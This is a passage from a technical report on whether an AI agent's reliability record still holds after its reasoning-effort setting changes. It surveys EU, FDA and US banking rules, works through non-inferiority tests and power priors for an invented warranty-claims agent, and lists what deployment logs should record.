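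Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would have covered the five weeks when Claude Code ran at medium effort by default, but it may be too short for a retailer that wants to compare this year's hiring season with last year's.

The Commission could clear up many of these doubts in the guidelines on substantial modification that Article 96 requires it to issue. They appear in its list of planned guidance, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The drafts it published in May 2026 cover which systems are high-risk. As of November 2026, it doesn't seem to have published any on modification.

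### Medical software in the US

Many medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. The FDA's 2017 guidance *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change to an Existing Device* explains how to apply this rule to software changes.

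Take a cleared program that reads X-ray reports and flags patients who need a follow-up scan. The manufacturer wants to lower its effort from high to medium. Following the guidance, it would ask:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, or only return the device to its cleared specification? If so, the manufacturer documents the change and doesn't need a new submission. Lowering effort to save money does neither.
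2. Does the change create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared device doesn't already control effectively? A missed tumor is significant harm, so a higher chance of missing one could require a new submission.
3. Does the change require a new or modified safeguard against significant harm? The manufacturer might need one if the program skipped more checks at medium.
4. Could the change significantly affect clinical functions or performance that are directly tied to the intended use? Finding patients who need follow-up is the whole purpose of the program, so a noticeable drop would count.

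If none of these points to a new submission, the manufacturer documents its reasoning and confirms the decision with its usual testing. An unexpected test result can reverse the decision. This is stricter than the AI Act in one respect, because the manufacturer has to consider the change's possible effects before it has observed any.

The FDA also has a way to approve changes before the manufacturer makes them. Congress authorized "predetermined change control plans" in December 2022, and the FDA finalized its guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

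- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with criteria they have to meet
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without another submission, provided it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use.

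For the X-ray program, the plan might let the manufacturer switch to medium effort only if the program still finds at least 95% of the patients who need follow-up in a fixed set of 2,000 reports. If it finds less than 95%, the manufacturer would have to keep it at high effort or apply for a new clearance. These numbers are invented too, and neither FDA guidance mentions reasoning effort.

The recruiting example didn't include this option. The manufacturer doesn't need results at medium when it seeks approval, because the FDA approves the test along with the change. It's unclear whether the AI Act allows the same. A provider that put such a test in its conformity assessment would have planned the change in some detail, so it would have a much better case than one that only wrote "any effort level". But it still wouldn't have assessed the agent's performance at medium.

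### Bank models in the US

US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk, on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) contains the new version, issued jointly with two other agencies, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces it to national banks. Advice for banks that still relies on SR 11-7 is therefore out of date.

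The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are left to choose suitable controls for such systems under their own risk management. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, though regulators can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

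So a bank that lowers the effort setting of an agent handling disputed card payments has no duty under this guidance to validate it again. The bank could still apply the principles, which fit the situation fairly well. Validation normally comes before a model's first use, and how often it is repeated depends partly on how often and how extensively the model changes. If a bank has to use a model before validation is complete, the Federal Reserve suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. For example, a bank that urgently needed to cut costs could use medium effort only for disputes below $50 until it had test results.

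The advice on vendors' models is that a bank should document, justify and evaluate any customization as part of validation. It should also keep checking that the model is accurate and fit for purpose, even if the vendor won't disclose the code or the data. Those checks could catch a change to a default setting that the bank didn't request. None of this is required for an agent, but it is good practice by analogy.

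### Agents outside all three regimes

None of these texts requires the refund shop to test medium effort before using it, log the effort level or tell its customers, because the shop sells clothes rather than medical devices and its agent doesn't screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Most coding assistants, research agents and customer service agents also fall outside these requirements. A contract could still impose such duties. If the shop ran the agent for other retailers and had promised them 90% accuracy, it would have to meet that promise at any effort level.

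## How much of the old reliability record can be kept?

An operator can test the old and new effort levels on the same tasks and keep the parts of the record where reliability drops by no more than a limit set beforehand. The operator can also give the old results partial weight when estimating reliability at the new level, but they are weak evidence about rare, severe failures at that level.

The refund shop has no results at medium effort yet, so this section uses another invented agent, which decides warranty claims for an appliance maker. At high effort, the agent got 940 of 1,000 past claims right. The appliance maker wants to move it to medium.

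### A procedure

1. Write down the claim that the record supported, including the kind of task and the success rate. "It works well" is too vague to test, but "it decides at least 90% of our ordinary warranty claims correctly" can be tested.
2. Set the largest loss the firm would accept in return for the savings.
3. Choose the tasks, then run both levels on all of them with everything else fixed.
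4. Count the tasks lost and gained at the new level.
5. Read the failures at both levels and sort them by type and severity.
6. Accept the new level, reject it, test further, or allow it only for some kinds of task.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that choosing pairs after seeing the outcomes biases the comparison, so the tasks have to be chosen first. An engineer who drops a few "unfair" claims after the agent has failed them at medium effort introduces this bias.

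The firm should run high again even though it already has 1,000 results, because those results are months old and the harness or the vendor's service may have changed since then. If it compares the old runs at high with new runs at medium, it will attribute the effects of any such changes to effort. For the same reason, it should mix the order of the new high and medium runs, which Moon didn't do when comparing explicit and blank settings.

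Some apparent failures will be grading errors. When Liu and colleagues built their software tests, they found 28 defects in their own grading programs, 24 of which rejected correct work. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model. A lost task is a good place to look for such a defect, because the agent may have reached the right result by a method the grader wasn't written to accept.

Reading an agent's failed runs also shows what kind of fix they need. In *CAE-Bench* (2026), where agents write programs for engineering simulations, GPT-6 Luna's score on one group of tasks fell from 42.25 at xhigh effort to 38.18 at max. At max, it submitted no program on 17 tasks. A longer time limit could address those failures, but it wouldn't help with programs that gave wrong answers.

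This step isn't cheap. Sun and colleagues spent about $3,860 to have a model label 2,067 agent trajectories, or $1.87 each, and about $7,470 on the benchmark runs. The appliance maker can save money by reading only the claims where the two levels disagreed, plus a sample of the rest.

### Fixing the largest acceptable loss

*Humans vs. Machines* (2026), which compares people with agents at working out what a program does, points out that a test for a difference can't show that two groups are the same. A small enough test will find no difference between almost any two settings, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to conclude from such a result that the settings are equally good.

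A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new setting. It starts from the assumption that the new setting is unacceptably worse and asks whether the data rule that out. In the notation of *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), let Δ be the new success rate minus the old one, and let ε be the margin, meaning the largest loss the operator would accept. The assumption to reject is

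Δ ≤ −ε

The new setting passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval for Δ is above −ε.

The operator has to fix the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise it can pick a margin that the interval passes. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of 2 points to compare accuracy, and recommends a smaller one for anyone for whom a wrong action is much worse than a review.

The firm can work out a ceiling for its margin from money. Suppose medium effort saves $0.15 per claim and a wrong decision costs $5 on average. The two cancel out at

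0.15 / 5 = 3 percentage points

If the loss is larger than 3 points, medium costs more than it saves. At exactly 3 points the firm breaks even, so a careful operator would choose a smaller number. We will use 3, which favors medium.

The savings also need checking, because lower effort doesn't guarantee them. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* counts a method as more efficient only if its results are non-inferior and the data clearly show that it uses less of some resource. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), where agents build software for running AI models, the high-effort run cost less than the medium-effort run for both agents tested.

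### The warranty agent's test

The firm runs 200 recent claims once at each level:

| | Right at medium | Wrong at medium |
|---|---|---|
| **Right at high** | 176 | 12 |
| **Wrong at high** | 6 | 6 |

High gets 188 right and medium gets 182. The 12 lost and 6 gained claims determine both the difference and its uncertainty:

- difference = (6 − 12) / 200 = −3 points
- standard error = √(18 − 6²/200) / 200 ≈ 2.1 points
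- approximate 95% interval = −3 ± 1.96 × 2.1, or −7.1 to +1.1 points

The lower end is well below −3, so medium effort fails the test. The data are compatible with anything from a 7-point loss, which would cost the firm more than twice what it saves, to a slight improvement.

A test for a difference would have led to a different decision. The paired test used earlier for gained and lost tasks gives p ≈ 0.24 here, which many engineers would take as permission to switch. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents after a change, also starts by assuming that nothing got worse. Its comparison of the two pass rates gives p ≈ 0.13, so it wouldn't flag a regression at the usual 5% threshold. That assumption is sensible for a check that runs after every small code change, since constant alarms would make the check useless. But it's wrong for deciding whether a 94% success rate still applies,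 because the less the firm tests, the more easily the change passes.

*HALT* (2026) reports a real case of this kind. It tests a rule that makes a search agent stop sooner, and the rule passes only if the results rule out an accuracy loss of more than 2 points. In one comparison, the rule saved about 2.6 rounds of searching per question and lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. But the interval for the change in accuracy ran from −2.6 to +0.8 points, so the rule failed because a loss of more than 2 points was still possible. It passed the other five comparisons for models of the same size.

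Failing doesn't show that medium is worse by more than 3 points. It shows that the firm doesn't yet know enough to switch.

### Narrowing the interval

The firm could run the same 200 claims more often or add new ones. If the two effort levels disagreed on 18 claims by chance, repeated runs will average out the luck. If medium always fails 12 of those claims and high always fails the other 6, further runs will give the same answers, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the 200 claims are typical.

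The table shows the interval for each case, assuming that the measured loss stays at 3 points:

| Test at each level | Disagreement is all chance | Half chance | Not chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 claims, one run | −7.1 to +1.1 | −7.1 to +1.1 | −7.1 to +1.1 |
| 200 claims, eight runs | −4.5 to −1.5 | −6.1 to +0.1 | −7.1 to +1.1 |
| 1,600 claims, one run | −4.5 to −1.5 | −4.5 to −1.5 | −4.5 to −1.5 |

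Using the same 1,600 runs on new claims would narrow the interval at least as much as using them on repeats. Repeats are still worthwhile if finding and grading new claims is expensive, and the firm needs them to learn whether medium effort is consistent on each claim. But it can't count eight runs of one claim as eight claims. Different claims can also be related, for instance if forty concern the same faulty dishwasher. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a version of the non-inferiority test for data grouped this way.

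None of these intervals meets the 3-point margin, and a larger test wouldn't change that if the measured loss stayed at 3 points. A setting can pass only if its true loss is smaller than the margin. If medium's true loss were 1 point and the levels disagreed as often as before, a test on 200 claims would pass it only about 15% of the time. The firm would need about 1,760 claims for an 80% chance of passing.

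So small tests are safe, but they mostly reject changes that would have done no harm. It's better to do this calculation before running the test. A firm that can test only 200 claims and wants a 3-point margin will probably stay at high effort, unless medium turns out to be better.

Repeating the test until it passes would defeat its purpose. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* calls for one main comparison chosen in advance, or a correction for extra comparisons and repeated looks at the data. If these results show that medium effort did fine on refrigerator claims, the firm can make that its next hypothesis, but it has to test it on new ones.

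### Counting old results in part

The non-inferiority test gives a yes or no, but the firm may also want the best estimate of the success rate at medium effort, for example to decide how many staff it needs to handle complaints. The model succeeded on 182 of 200 new claims at medium and 940 of 1,000 old claims at high. Ignoring the old results wastes information about the same model doing the same job, but counting them all equally with the new ones treats the two effort levels as identical.

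A power prior is a compromise that statisticians use mainly in clinical trials, to borrow from earlier trials. It counts each old result as a fraction w of a new one, where w is between 0 and 1. If the firm starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely before any results arrive, the estimate is

(1 + 940w + 182) / (2 + 1,000w + 200)

| Weight w | Old claims counted | Estimated success rate | Standard deviation |
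|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90.6% | 2.0 points |
| 0.1 | 100 | 91.7% | 1.6 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 93.4% | 0.7 points |

The bottom row is mostly an estimate for the high setting, although it looks the most precise. It makes 91%, the rate the medium setting actually scored, look very unlikely. With 1,000 claims a month, the firm would expect 66 errors at weight 1 and 94 at weight 0.

The choice of weight therefore needs a reason. The new results can't supply much of one, since a single pair of success rates has little information about how closely two levels are related. Previous changes of effort are a better guide. If such changes typically move the success rate by s, up or down, the old rate p from n attempts deserves roughly this weight:

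w = 1 / (1 + n × s² / (p(1 − p)))

For the warranty agent, a typical shift of 1 point gives a weight of 0.36, and a shift of 2 points gives 0.12. In the Terminal-Bench results from Sun and colleagues, reducing effort from high to medium lowered each of the five models' scores by between 5.6 and 10.1 points. A shift of 6 points gives a weight of about 0.015, so the 1,000 old claims count for about 15 new ones. On the corrected software repairs, the average score hardly changed, but individual models' scores typically rose or fell by about 5 points, which gives a weight of about 0.02. Each of those scores comes from 44 tasks run once, so much of the movement could be chance. Because the real shift may be smaller and the right weight larger, the appliance maker should report the estimate at several weights.

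The formula treats a rise and a fall in success as equally likely, but lowering effort more often lowers success. An estimate for medium effort that borrows from the high-effort results will therefore tend to be too high. The firm should base the decision to switch on the paired test alone and use the borrowed estimate for planning.

The old record can have different weights for different claims. If the agent's trajectories for simple claims look the same at both effort levels, with the same lookups in the same order, a weight near 1 is reasonable for those claims. The weight should be near 0 for claims where the agent now skips a check.

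### Rare, severe failures

Both methods average over all errors, so neither a margin of 3 points nor an estimate of 91.7% protects against the worst ones. Suppose the worst thing the warranty agent can do is tell a customer that a recalled heater is safe to use. At medium effort, the agent could make one more of these errors and still pass the test by making fewer small ones.

A random sample isn't much use here either. If the agent makes no severe errors in 200 claims at medium effort, the 95% upper bound on its severe error rate is still about 1.5%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 claims without a severe error.

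For severe errors, the old record should get a weight of 0 unless the firm has direct evidence that the relevant steps haven't changed. The lookup that reveals a recall is the kind of step an agent might skip at lower effort, so the two effort levels are least likely to be alike on these errors. If the old record contains no severe errors in 1,000 claims, giving it full weight would lower the upper bound on the severe error rate to about 0.25%, but only by assuming that the two levels are alike.

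Testing the dangerous cases directly is far more efficient. Suppose recalled appliances make up 1% of claims. A random sample of 200 would contain about two. If the firm instead builds 100 test claims about recalled appliances and the medium setting makes no severe error, the upper bound is about 3% of recall claims, or 0.03% of all claims. That is 50 times tighter than the random sample's bound, with half as many attempts. The calculation is valid only if the error can't occur on other claims and the test claims resemble real ones. The firm must also keep these results out of its average, because the test set deliberately contains too many hard cases.

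Better still, the harness can check every serial number against the recall list and block the reply on a match, whatever the effort level.

### What a record should contain

A success rate can't be reused if nobody knows what produced it. Moon's terms of an API contract are a good start, and an agent needs a few more entries:

| Entry | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Model version | the name requested and the name the response returned |
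| Requested level | the value sent, or "blank" |
| Resolved default | the level applied when the setting was blank, and how the operator knows |
| Thinking mode | adaptive, off or another mode, and whether the model keeps reasoning from earlier turns |
| Thinking budget | the number of tokens, if the model takes one |
| Output limit | the cap on each request, and how often responses reached it |
| Harness version | the software, prompt and tools, and any limit on steps or time |
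| Changes during the task | the level on every request |
| Reasoning tokens | the count for every request |
| Latency | the typical time per task and the slowest cases |

Most of these entries matter because leaving them vague has already caused problems for someone. A model name, for example, can be an alias. According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, as of September 2026, requests for `gpt-5.6` go to GPT-5.6 Sol. The same page explains that GPT-5.6 models by default reuse available reasoning from all earlier turns, while earlier models use only the current turn's. An operator who upgrades without changing any setting therefore changes which reasoning the model can use. The response includes a field that confirms which behavior applied.

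A model can have thinking modes other than on and off. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, has a `between_tools` mode, in which it responds without reasoning first. Anthropic allows this mode only at high effort or below, and the effort level can't change mid-conversation while the mode is on.

Liu and colleagues' early runs of GLM-5.3 flash had no output cap because their software wrote the cap into a field that the provider accepted but ignored. They corrected the field, confirmed that it worked, and repeated the affected runs. Limits on turns can matter as much as limits on output. On one of their tasks, building a circuit simulator, the same model got 0 of 10 circuits right with 100 turns and passed with 200.

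A reliability record also needs to name the harness, because the same model at the same effort level can perform differently in another one. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed test for agents that operate a computer, ran GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort in two harnesses. Luna scored 61.8% and averaged 74 seconds per task in a harness that called the model directly. In OpenAI's Codex, it scored 75.6% and averaged 145 seconds.

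Moon adds two practices worth copying. The first is to record how each attempt ended: right, wrong, cut off by the output limit, no answer for another reason, or a failure on the vendor's side. The second is to separate what the documentation states from what a response confirmed. A "medium" setting returned in the response is better evidence than one listed only in the manual, and the operator can't tell later which it was unless the log records it.

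### What logging tools record in 2026

Vendors return some of this automatically, including the count of reasoning tokens, but an operator using several vendors will want one format for all of them. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for calls to AI models. Each call is recorded as a "span", an entry with a list of attributes and a start and end time, which give the latency. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.41 of the conventions added reasoning tokens. The conventions were still in development as of May 2026, with no public date for a stable version, so attribute names could change.

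An operator can judge effective effort from the count of reasoning tokens, but requested effort has to be logged separately. Traceloop's OpenTelemetry-based logging software records it for OpenAI models, along with the output limit and the model that actually answered. An operator using another tool can send one test request and check the log for the effort level. If it's missing, the harness can add it as a custom attribute. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for running evaluations, already had options for both an effort level and a reasoning budget in 2025, and it saves a run's model settings in the log.

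Published results are less complete. The public data for DeepSWE, the long software tasks that Sun and colleagues reanalyzed, include the effort level for every run. But the trajectories for Claude Sonnet 5 have no reasoning-token counts, so readers can't use them to check how much of its cost at each level came from reasoning. The AI Act's logging duties don't mention the effort level, so in practice operators record it only if they choose to.

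### One record per level, range or rule

The operator also has to decide what one record covers. Grading often takes the most work, so it makes sense to count graded attempts. If a person needs five minutes to grade a warranty claim, grading 200 attempts takes about 17 hours.

| One record for each | Graded attempts (200 claims, three levels) | What the operator can do without a new test |
|---|---|---|
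| level | 200 per level used | run that level |
| tested range | 600 | switch freely between low, medium and high |
| rule for choosing effort | 200 | let the rule choose |

Keeping a separate record for each effort level is the simplest option and supports the strongest claims, because the 94% for high effort isn't averaged with worse results from other levels. It is also the cheapest option if the firm uses only one level. However, each new level starts with an empty record.

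A record for a range of effort levels suits an operator who changes levels often, or who sells an agent that lets customers choose the level. It should give the lowest success rate in the range, since a customer may choose that level. The range should include only levels that someone has tested, even though testing just the two ends would save money, because results at neighboring levels can be a poor guide. In *Singularity-Bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 built software that earned more than the existing program SGLang at medium, xhigh and max, but not at low or high. This may be partly chance, since there appears to have been only one run per level. The high run also stopped itself after 7.2 hours, while the medium run went on for 9.4. Even so, an operator who had tested only medium and xhigh would have guessed wrong about high.

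If a rule sets the effort level, such as "medium for simple claims, high for anything involving a recall", the reliability record covers the agent and the rule together. It doesn't show how well the agent would do at either level on the claims the rule assigns to the other. If an engineer moves the line between simple and difficult claims, the firm has to retest at least the claims whose effort level changed. A combined record is the best choice when the rule is stable, but a poor one when someone adjusts the rule every week.

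All three kinds of record need new results when the model changes. Anthropic recommends retesting at every level, which it calls an "effort sweep". For moving to GPT-5.6, OpenAI recommends keeping the old level as a baseline and also testing one level lower. On 200 claims, a sweep of five levels takes 1,000 attempts, while OpenAI's version takes 400.

The winning score in a sweep tends to slightly overstate how well that level will do, because even if all five levels were equally good, one would score highest by luck. The firm could run all five levels on the same 50 claims and then test the chosen level on 200 others, for a total of 450 attempts. Only the results from those 200 belong in the new record.
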